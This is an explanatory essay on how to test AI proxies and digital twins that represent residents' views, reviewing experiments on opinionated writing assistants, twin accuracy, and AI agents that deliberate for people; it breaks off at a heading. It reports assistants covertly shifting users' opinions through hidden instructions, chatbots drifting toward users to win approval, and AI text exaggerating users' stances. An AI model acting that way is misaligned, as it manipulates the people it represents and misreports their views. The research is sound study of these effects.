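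Researchers could also warn residents beforehand that some statements will be deliberately wrong, without saying which. People would then read more suspiciously than they normally do, but the correction would still work within the study because they would read the proxy's real statements just as suspiciously. If the proxies are taking part in a real consultation, the researchers must also remove every planted statement before the council sees the results.

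## Writing assistants given an opinion at random

Planted errors show how often people approve a statement that contradicts their views, but not whether the statement changed their minds. An ordinary proxy's output depends on the person's views, so if the two match afterwards, the cause could be accuracy or persuasion. Researchers who study AI writing tools avoid this problem by choosing the tool's opinion at random.

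### Two assistants with opposite leans

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group wrote without help. The other two used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

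Five hundred other people then judged the sentences. Of the sentences written without an assistant, 28 percent argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the favourable and critical assistants each made writers about twice as likely to argue for the opinion it was given.

The effect was largest among writers who took less than 160 seconds, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. But it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. On average, writers with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any of its words.

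Everyone later answered a survey that asked whether social media is good for society. Of the people who had written alone, 35 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. The writing shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations but the survey answers by only about 0.2, so a text that someone has worked on with an AI is a poor measure of how far their view has moved.

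Few people noticed the writing assistant's slant. When it matched their own opinion, 10 percent said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent when it opposed their opinion. Residents may likewise be slowest to notice a proxy's error when the error exaggerates a view they already hold.

Those two percentages rely on people's memory of their earlier opinion. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about that opinion only after the task, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to it. The assistants affected these recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If the recollections moved in the same direction as current opinions and the two measures are comparable, subtracting recalled opinions from current ones would have hidden about two thirds of the effect.

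### What random assignment rules out

Random assignment gives each group roughly the same mix of opinions at the start, so if people with the favourable assistant end up more favourable, their earlier opinions can't be the reason. A news story that week, or the effort of writing about the topic, would affect all the groups alike. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other also removes any effect of using an assistant at all, because only the assistant's lean differs. Any systematic difference between their later views must therefore come from that lean.

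This reasoning works without a record of people's prior views, but it applies only to averages and can't identify which people the assistant influenced. It also doesn't prove that people's beliefs changed, because they might have adjusted their survey answers to please the researchers. That seems unlikely to explain much here, since only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

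In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant given an opinion at random, and replayed each writing session for them. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on what they had read. Topics raised in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

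A resident who can edit her proxy's statement may feel the same way. Being able to change it doesn't prove that its reasons were hers, so researchers should collect her reasons before she sees any.

### Later experiments and failed warnings

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured testing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range.

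Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect. Reading a proxy's finished statement is more like reading a list than like writing with an assistant, so half a point may be too high an estimate for proxies. But a proxy's statement, unlike a list of arguments, is presented as the reader's own opinion.

About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose whether to accept suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably favored testing less to begin with, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

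The other experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who wrote with an assistant shifted towards the side it favoured, while the views of people without one did not change. The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

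In these experiments, the researchers fixed the assistant's lean for each topic instead of drawing it at random. If using any assistant, whatever its lean, made people like standardised tests more, the results for that topic would look the same as if the lean had changed their views. That explanation is not very plausible. The mixture of liberal and conservative leans in the four-topic experiment makes it less so, and the 2023 design rules it out.

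The failed debriefing is also a problem for researchers who plan to show residents false statements of their views, because explaining the deception may not undo its effect. To check whether showing each resident her recorded answer works better, researchers would have to ask for her view again after the debriefing.

### Moving a proxy's statement by a known distance

Random assignment could work for proxies as well. Researchers would record a resident's prior view and then randomly give her a statement that matches it, or one that is 20 points higher or lower on the 100-point scale. She would say whether the statement represents her and then give her view again. Suppose 600 residents take part, 200 for each kind of statement, with these invented results:

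| Position of the statement | Residents who endorse it | Average change in view |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below prior view | 55% | −5 |
| Same as prior view | 85% | +1 |
| 20 points above prior view | 61% | +7 |

The statements in the top and bottom rows are 40 points apart, relative to the residents' prior views, and the changes in view are 12 points apart. The residents therefore moved by

(7 − (−5)) ÷ 40 = 0.30

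points for every point of error in the statement, or 6 points for an error of 20. Any drift that affects everyone equally, such as the 1 point in the middle row, cancels out in the subtraction.

Endorsement fell from 85 percent to an average of 58 percent when the statement was wrong, so the residents were paying some attention to its position. But more than half still endorsed a statement that was 20 points off, and persuasion can't fully explain this. Even if the entire 6-point average shift came from the endorsers, they moved only about 10 points on average (6 ÷ 0.58), which left the statement about 10 points from their new view.

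If endorsement fell sharply and people's views did not change, an endorsement would be good evidence that a statement was accurate. High endorsement without a change in views would suggest that people were approving statements loosely, perhaps out of politeness or because the wording was vague. Testing errors of several sizes would also show how wrong a statement has to be before people reject it.

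*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing evidence. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI then generated another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writers had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. When they preferred it, about half said it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers who did not know which paragraphs came from the AI judged its versions 4.5 points more extreme than the writers' own on a 100-point scale.

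Writers may have accepted this exaggeration because the prose was better, since readers also found the AI versions clearer and much more informative. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues generated several drafts and picked the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI text in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9, probably because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident. Researchers who move the stance of a proxy's statement up or down therefore need to keep its clarity and confidence the same, or they will not know which of these residents are responding to.

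Researchers also need to have readers who don't know the intended position place the statement on the scale, to check that it really is 20 points off. Instructing the model is not enough, because when Röttger and colleagues told the AI to preserve the writer's stance, the exaggeration did not fall significantly.

Researchers need to treat residents near the ends of the scale separately. A resident at 90 can't receive a statement 20 points higher. If researchers always give her a lower one, she may seem persuaded when she isn't, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing has influenced them. Researchers should limit the random choice between higher and lower statements to residents who start between 20 and 80.

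### When the model moves towards the user

Jakesch and colleagues found that when a writer argued strongly against the opinion assigned to an early version of their assistant, its suggestions began to support the writer's view instead. The researchers fixed this by inserting a hidden reminder of the assigned opinion just before the writer's latest sentence. The same tendency to follow the writer can hide a proxy's mistakes when researchers test it.

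*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much both the person and the chatbot changed position during a conversation. The researchers recruited 266 people and assigned each a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants debated a chatbot set up to oppose their view. Others debated a personalised version that also had their background details and initial opinion. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view. Afterwards the participants rated their position again, and the researchers had the model produce a rating based on the conversation.

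| Group | Average change in person's rating | Average change in model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Both the people and the chatbots moved on the five-point scale, but the people who debated a chatbot did not move significantly more than those who read the statement. The gap between people and the ordinary chatbot halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 44 of the ordinary chatbot's 84 conversations, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 22 mainly because the person did.

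The figures for people are hard to interpret, because Jiang and colleagues counted the size of each change and ignored its direction. One person who goes from 2 to 3 and another who goes from 3 to 2 both count as a change of 1, so ordinary inconsistency adds to the total. And since every participant met an opposing view, the experiment can show what a conversation adds to a written statement, but not how a different lean would have affected them. (The group sizes in the paper also add up to 249, although it gives the total as 259.)

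A proxy that drifts in this way can look accurate. Suppose its first statement places a resident at 60 on the road charge when she is at 40. She objects that her brother drives to night shifts, and the proxy produces a new statement at 45. Reading the first statement has also moved her to 43. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2 because the proxy moved 15 points and she moved 3. A researcher who compares only the final positions will record an error of 2 points.

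The revised statement may represent her well, and a proxy that accepts corrections is useful. But she supplied the correction herself, so the error of 20 is the better guide to how well the proxy would speak for her when she is away.

Her approval may also reflect how agreeable the proxy was. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy topics with a chatbot that used one of four styles, chosen at random. One style put accuracy ahead of agreement. In separate factual tests, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, this version was right 81.9 percent of the time, versus 59.6 percent for the same model without special instructions. But participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. There was no significant difference between styles in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people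 per style, the study could have missed a modest difference. Extra flattery did not raise ratings above those of the ordinary model, which already tended to agree with users.

Researchers should therefore save a proxy's first statement before the resident responds to it, and score it against her prior view. They should also keep the later versions to see which of them changed position. To learn whether her corrections taught the proxy anything beyond the point she corrected, they can test it on a question she has answered for the researchers but never discussed with the proxy.

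## Digital twins checked against answers the person had already given

Researchers can test a proxy without showing its output to the person. They ask her a set of questions, build the proxy from some of her answers and have it predict the rest, which are called held-out answers. For example, a resident might answer 50 questions about transport, and the proxy might receive 40 of her answers. The researchers then count how many of the other 10 it predicts correctly.

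One way to test a proxy is to compare its answers with answers the person had already given. The person never reads the proxy's text, so it can't change her mind or impress her with good prose. She also doesn't have to remember what she used to think or contradict a friendly interviewer. Survey researchers mostly use this method on digital twins, which are proxies that fill in questionnaires as a particular person would.

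### Dividing by the person's own consistency

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 people in the United States. An AI interviewer spent two hours asking each person about their life and their views on current issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. To create each twin, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

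The twins chose the same survey answer as their person 68.85 percent of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers. This second figure is their test-retest agreement, and Park and colleagues divided by it:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85.

The twins got fewer than 70 percent of the answers right. The figure people often quote for this result, "85 percent accurate", means that the twins matched people 85 percent as well as people matched themselves.

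Dividing a proxy's accuracy by the person's own consistency accounts for people who change their answers, but it can also hide the proxy's errors. Suppose two residents each have 100 held-out answers, and each proxy matches 60 of them. The first resident repeats 90 of her answers two weeks later, so her proxy scores 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67. The second repeats only 65, so his proxy scores 60 ÷ 65 = 0.92, although it was wrong just as often. Researchers should therefore publish the raw match rates too.

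Test-retest agreement is a useful ceiling, but a proxy can break through it. Suppose a resident wavers about a bus lane and supports it on 80 percent of the occasions when someone asks. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A proxy that always answers "support" will match her 80 percent of the time, so it scores 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. A proxy that scores 1 may therefore still have room to improve.

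### What a guess would score

Some survey answers are so common that a model can often get them right without knowing anything about the person. In autumn 2026, Park and colleagues revised their paper under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They rebuilt the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared them with a rule that always picks the most common answer. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' test-retest agreement.

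| Source of the answers | Matches with the participant | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A rule that ignores the person entirely already scores 0.75, so 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. It is more informative to ask how far the interview moved the twins from the common answer towards the person's own consistency:

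(69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 ÷ 20.2 = 0.50.

The interviews took the twins halfway, and adding survey answers took them about two thirds of the way. Demographics alone took them only 5 percent of the way. The comparison puts the twins at a slight disadvantage, because the rule relies on knowing which answer is most common. The interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals that their age, race and politics did not.

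Held-out answers are a test only if the proxy hasn't already received them in another form. If a resident tells the interviewer that she opposes the road charge, a survey question about road charges only tests whether the proxy can repeat this. Park and colleagues looked for such overlaps by comparing 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. Repeating a stated view is part of a delegate's job, but it doesn't show how well the proxy would answer for her on something nobody asked her about.

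Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it but wrote the revision afterwards, so independent tests are especially valuable.

### Nineteen new studies of people who already had twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the largest such test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Of these people, 1,784 then took part in 19 new studies. The twins also answered the questions in the new studies, which gave 164 outcomes to compare, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

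Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the gap between the person's answer and the twin's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale, so accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
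|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given 500 of a person's answers were only 0.014 more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given only the person's demographics. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it was still weak.

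Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy because it depends on how people compare with one another. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might put both at 3, and twins based on full data might put them at 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. That might be enough for a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but it wouldn't help a resident whose proxy speaks for her, because the proxy would still get her position wrong by the same amount.

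Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, including 0.78 for personality traits. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's team calculated each correlation across the questions one person answered, while they calculated theirs across people answering the same question. For example, nearly every resident cares more about safe crossings than about the colour of the bus shelters, so a twin that puts crossings first will correlate well with almost any resident, even if it contains nothing particular to that person.

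*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several newer models on 17 tasks and found the same pattern. The correlations within each person's set of answers were medium to large, but the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. In about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than a random baseline could produce.

The tests also differed in how closely the new questions resembled the data used to build the twins. Park and colleagues asked about lasting attitudes to subjects such as religion and race relations, and the interviews used to build their twins covered people's lives and social views. Peng and colleagues often asked people to react to material they had never seen. This probably explains some of the difference in results. A proxy in a public consultation would have to answer both kinds of question.

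Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions and on questions where some answers make a person look better, which is a problem for using twins in consultations. Their twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. A council relying on such twins could get a less accurate picture of its poorer residents' views.

The revised paper by Park and colleagues challenges Peng and colleagues' finding that twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, a twin's answers were on average 0.175 of the scale away from those of a generic model with no personal information, but 0.252 away from those of its own person. When Park and colleagues gave their twins both interviews and survey answers, the twins matched their own person 73 percent of the time and the generic model only 64 percent.

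Twins can evidently move well away from the default, at least on familiar survey questions. But the two papers used different questions, measures and models, so the newer result doesn't overturn the older one. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation across all their settings was 0.232. Their data are public, so researchers could rerun the test with the latest models to see how much of the problem remains.

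### Scoring a twin against the wrong person

A simple way to find out how much a twin's score depends on the individual is to compare its answers with someone else's. Researchers already have every participant's answers, so they can pair each twin with a randomly chosen other participant and count the matches again. The other person's answers work as a decoy, and nobody has to read or judge anything. (Asking the person herself to judge decoys is a different test, because it also depends on whether she can recognise her own view.)

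Suppose 200 residents each have 40 held-out answers, with these invented results:

| Answers being tested | Match with the right resident | Match with another resident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model given no personal information | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Resident, two weeks later | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The mismatched-pair score measures how often a model's answers match those of the wrong resident. The generic model matches 60 percent of the right resident's answers because it gives common ones, and it matches the wrong resident's just as often. The twin matches the right resident's answers 10 points more often than the wrong resident's, so it has picked up something particular to that person. For the residents' own later answers, the same gap is 30 points, so the twin has captured about a third of what sets residents apart.

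The correlation that Peng and colleagues found allows a rough estimate for real twins. By the formula used earlier for personality scores from chats, on a question with a correlation of 0.197, a twin's typical gap from its own person is

√(1 − 0.197) = 0.90

times its gap from a stranger. The twin is therefore only about 10 percent closer to its own person. This is the most favourable case, because the formula assumes that twins' answers have the same average and spread as people's. In the 19 studies, the twins' averages often differed from people's, and their answers usually varied less.

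To check that a mismatched-pair score isn't luck, researchers can shuffle the pairings a thousand times. If hardly any shuffle produces as many matches as the true pairing, chance is unlikely to explain the score. They can also repeat Carlson's choice among three without asking anyone to recognise themselves. They compare each twin's answers with those of its own person and two other people, then check whether twins match their own person best more than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

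A random stranger may be too easy a decoy. If the resident is 70 and conservative and the stranger is 25 and liberal, a twin could match her better just by relying on stereotypes about older conservatives. Researchers should run the test again with decoys of the same age, sex, education and politics. If the twin's advantage then disappears, it came from describing her group.

As with Carlson's random profiles, a low score may only mean that people are alike. If 95 percent of residents want safer crossings, a twin that correctly gives that answer for one resident will also match almost any other. Researchers therefore need to consider the mismatched-pair score together with the ordinary match rate.

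### Would the group have reached the same result?

Other people in a consultation respond to what a representative contributes, so Jarrett and colleagues judge representatives by how they affect the group's decision.

They argue that requiring a proxy to produce the same words as the person is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because two differently worded comments can have the same effect. It is too lenient because small errors can grow as a discussion goes on. Instead, they ask how satisfied each member would be with the outcome, which they call the member's payoff. If *g* is a member's payoff, the proxies represent the group well when, for every member,

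average *g* with proxies = average *g* with the people themselves.

The averages cover many repetitions of the process, since people and models don't always respond the same way. Ideally, the two sides should be equal for every decision process in which the proxies might be used. Jarrett and colleagues measure how far the proxies fall short as the largest difference between the two sides across those processes.

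Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with records of 1,662 group discussions in the UK. In each one, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on. The members then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to act as proxies for the members and write their criticisms. Each proxy received the person's opinion on the question, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers then tested the proxies on 330 discussions whose members and questions had not appeared in training.

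Researchers replaced either one member's criticism or everyone's with criticism written by a model, let the mediator revise the draft again, and compared the new statement with the one based on the real criticisms. A separate model estimated how strongly each person would agree with each statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained proxies wrote the replacements, but fell significantly when untrained models did.

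When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's criticism with a proxy's, an AI judge found little difference between the statements produced with good and bad proxies. They think this is because the mediator tends to ignore criticisms that differ from the rest. If the mediator would have ignored a person's objection anyway, a proxy that got it wrong would leave the outcome unchanged and pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence of the proxy's accuracy than it seems.

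Researchers could check for this by running the process twice more, once without her criticism and once with another person's instead. If the final statement stays the same each time, the test can't show whether her proxy represented her. Replacing everyone's criticisms is a harder test, and the largest trained model did clearly better on it than the others.

The proxies also had an easier job than speaking for someone absent, because they were given the person's own opinion on the question. Nobody asked the people whether they would accept the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the most solid basis for judging a representative and that their payoff model is only a substitute for it. Persuasion and politeness can't sway the model as they might a person, but its estimates may be wrong.

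### Reasons, emphasis and new questions

Matching a person's answers is a narrow test of a digital twin. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that the 85 percent result does not show whether a twin would convince people who know the person well or stay accurate over time.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tried the first of these with a model built from ten years of one researcher's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the researcher and the model at the same time, and 13 identified the real person. With only 20 people, that result could be due to guessing. A model could also pass this test by copying someone's jokes and spelling while getting her view of the road charge wrong.

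Matching survey answers also doesn't test whether a proxy has someone's reasons right. To test this, researchers can withhold people's written explanations from the proxy, as well as their survey answers. Readers who haven't seen the proxy's output can then list the reasons in each explanation before comparing them with the proxy's. When Zhang and Ma compared free text, twins with detailed personal information usually came closer to people's general meaning than twins with only demographics. But people mentioned more specific names, places and dates than any of the twins did. A proxy may therefore report that someone thinks the charge would hurt workers, but omit that their brother drives to night shifts.

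An ordinary match rate also gives every question equal weight. Suppose a proxy matches nine of a resident's ten held-out answers but gets the road charge wrong, for a score of 90 percent. If she had divided 100 points among the questions by importance and given 40 to the road charge, the proxy would score 60. Researchers should record these weights, like her prior view, before she sees any output.

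Digital twins are hardest to test on questions the person has never considered, because researchers can only hold out answers to questions they thought to ask. Many of those questions come from published surveys that the model may have seen in training. Peng and colleagues found that this matters, as their twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. A high score on well-known questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a proxy will handle a new proposal that someone makes during a meeting.

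Researchers can save the proxy's answer to a question about a proposal, ask the resident the same question, and only then show her what the proxy wrote. She may still be making up her mind as she answers, so researchers should ask some residents again before showing them any output, to see how settled their views are.

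## AI agents that deliberate for people, with views measured before and after

To learn whether reading a proxy's output changes people's minds, researchers have to record those people's views before and after they see their proxies at work. A test on held-out answers can't measure this change. Anthis and colleagues recorded views before and after for 746 people in the United States, whose AI agents spoke for them in policy discussions.

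### Three ways to divide a budget

Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic in AI policy. The task was always to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities were getting people's consent before using their data, restricting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and giving people control of their data and payment for its use.

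In direct discussion, participants joined a group chat with four AI agents that played other people. Another AI, the Policy Writer, turned the chat into a series of draft budgets. In the second process, an agent represented the participant. It asked how they would distribute the money, followed up with two more questions, and then spoke for them in a similar chat. In the third process, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with AI characters, and drafted the budget alone.

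Before and after each process, participants gave their own preferred budget. They also rated how important the topic was and how strong their opinions on it were.

| Process | Who spoke for the participant | Average change in the participant's own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant | 15.4 points |
| AI representative | An agent that had interviewed them | 13.9 points |
| Single AI | Nobody, but the AI summarised their opinion in up to 20 words | Less than 15.4 points |

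If Anthis and colleagues measured change the same way they measured the similarity of two budgets, the average participant with a representative moved about $14 of every $100 between priorities. The difference between 13.9 and 15.4 is statistically significant (p = 0.004).

### What people judged when they called their agent accurate

After all three processes, participants rated how accurately their agent had represented their opinions and reported whether it had said anything they wouldn't say. They generally considered it accurate and had few objections to what it said.

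Participants had very little text to judge. The agents' instructions called for three messages, most of them 5 to 15 words long, so a typical agent probably said fewer than 50 words. An agent has few chances to get anything wrong when it asks for "strong accountability" in a dozen words. The question also came at the end of the study, after participants' own budgets had changed and, for many, after another process on another topic.

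People who scored higher on a measure of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a favourable light, were more satisfied with all three processes. The same tendency could easily have raised their ratings of the agents' accuracy.

Anthis and colleagues also randomly assigned each agent a cooperativeness score, and the less cooperative agents pushed the participant's preferences more assertively. People with these agents leaned further towards being represented rather than speaking for themselves (p = 0.020). One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". An assertive agent may please people without describing them more accurately, so satisfaction with an agent is a poor measure of its accuracy.

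Because the scores were random, the same data could show whether assertive agents also changed people's own budgets more. The published analysis covers only how assertive agents affected which process people preferred.

The human experiment had no decoy, but one of the team's experiments with simulated people did. Language models played both the people and their agents in 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. Each simulated person then rated the policy from their own discussion and one from a discussion they had no part in. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a policy represented them, they gave their own group's policy 4.65 and the other group's 3.97. They found the rule they most wanted in 90 percent of their own groups' policies and in 69 percent of the others.

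They were often right about the other groups' policies, because 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. As with Forer's sketch, a text can fit someone well because it fits nearly everyone. A language model's ratings can't be used to predict how people would answer, but researchers could make the same comparison by showing each participant what another person's agent said on the same topic.

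### How much of the change is inconsistency?

The human experiment had no group that answered twice without going through a process in between, so it didn't measure how much answers change without one. Some change is likely, because people rarely divide 100 points among four priorities exactly the same way twice.

Suppose a participant's view never changes, but each answer she gives varies around it by chance, with a standard deviation of *σ* points for each priority. If this variation follows a normal curve, her two answers for one priority will differ by 2*σ*/√π, or 1.13*σ*, on average. Adding up the differences for four priorities and halving the sum gives

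½ × 4 × 1.13*σ* = 2.26*σ*.

This equals 13.9 when *σ* is 6.2. So if people's answers typically stray about 6 points from their settled view on each priority, that variation would produce the whole change without any persuasion. That much variation is quite plausible when people answer in multiples of five or ten.

An unexposed group would show the real figure, but researchers could not simply subtract it. Suppose people who saw no output changed by 12 points. The obvious conclusion is that the process added 1.9 points, but this is too low, because a real shift sometimes runs in the opposite direction to a chance one and partly cancels it. If both kinds of change follow normal curves centred on zero, their squares add up, so the real shift is

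√(13.9² − 12²) = 7.0 points.

The comparison between the two processes is more reliable, because the same people gave both sets of answers and were probably about equally inconsistent both times. Direct discussion seems to have changed people's budgets more than being represented by an AI agent did.

### Did people move towards their agent?

Anthis and colleagues report an average change of 13.9 points, but they don't compare the direction of the changes with what each person's agent said. Some people may have adopted their agent's position, while others may have reacted against it or followed a different agent in the chat.

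To tell whether a participant moved towards or away from her agent's position, researchers need both positions in the same form. They could have each agent privately fill in a budget before the discussion starts. If the agent's budget is 80 percent similar to the participant's budget from before the discussion and 88 percent similar to her budget from afterwards, she has moved 8 percentage points towards her agent's position.

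Some of this movement could happen even if she never saw the agent. Language models tend to give common answers, and people who start with an unusual answer tend to give a more common one the second time, so they will seem to move towards a text they haven't read. Researchers can check for this by also building agents for the unexposed group, hiding the output, and measuring how far people move towards it. If that group moves 3 points towards a hidden budget, exposure accounts for 5 of the 8 points.

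Researchers could also use the agent's private budget to test accuracy directly, if they withheld the participant's earlier answers from the agent. In this experiment, the software gave the agent those answers before the interview, so they could not be used for such a test.

Even a shift towards the agent's position might have other causes. Between the two surveys, participants answered interview questions, followed a discussion and saw several draft budgets. The Policy Writer had instructions to make real changes from one draft to the next, usually changing at least one priority by 10 points or more. The final survey began its budget question with "Now that you have been through the process", which some people may have taken as an invitation to change their answer.

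The single-AI process can't serve as the unexposed condition, because its participants also read a summary of their own opinion and three drafts. It could still help isolate the effect of the agents' discussion, since it includes an interview and a series of drafts but no debate.

### A control group that talked about travel

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had the kind of control group that the budget experiment lacked. It studied chatbots as discussion partners that were not instructed to persuade people or speak on their behalf. The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, first rated policy proposals on one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules or human-like chatbots. Three quarters of them, chosen at random, then discussed that topic with one of six AI models. The rest, the control group, talked to the same models about travel. Everyone then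 rated the proposals again.

Participants who discussed the policy topic changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions about American politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. Like the 13.9 points in the budget experiment, these averages count shifts in either direction and include the ordinary inconsistency in how people answer the same question twice. About 44 percent of these participants said the conversation had changed their views.

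The travel group took the same surveys and also chatted with an AI. This was especially useful because half the topics concerned chatbots, and ten minutes with any chatbot might change someone's views on them. Hewitt and colleagues told the models in this group to discuss only travel, in case participants brought up the policy questions they had just answered. The views of people who discussed the policy topic shifted significantly compared with the travel group's.

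One result shows why researchers need a comparison group. After the policy conversations, people's opinions were more spread out than before, with a standard deviation about 0.1 points higher. The increase was statistically significant when the researchers compared ratings before and after, but not when they compared it with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Chatbots may polarise people, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do, and without the travel group the researchers might have concluded that it did.

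Hewitt and colleagues also compared the shifts with those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens study balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the policy conversations as it had in the polls. They did not find this pattern in the travel group, and conclude that discussing the issue caused it. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large as the policy group, so a similar pattern would have been harder to detect there.

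The control group talked about travel, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about the policy. People in the other group spent about ten minutes on the policy, and some might have changed their minds just as much by writing down their own thoughts.

This is why the unexposed group in a proxy study should sit through the interview too. In the road-charge example, suppose the unexposed group had only talked about travel, and a third group gave the full interview but read no statement:

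| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about travel | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Interviewed about the charge | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Interviewed, then read the statement | 40 | 55 | 15 |

The change among residents who read the proxy's statement differed from the travel group's change by 13 points. The interview accounts for 4 of those points and the statement for 9. A researcher who had only the travel group for comparison would have attributed all 13 to the statement, including the 4 that arose during the interview.

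Anthis and colleagues recorded residents' prior views before the interview, so their figures include any change the interview caused. Researchers could ask again between the interview and the output, and score the proxy against that more recent view. But residents would then answer the same question three times, and answering can affect what they say next.

### What asking first can do to people

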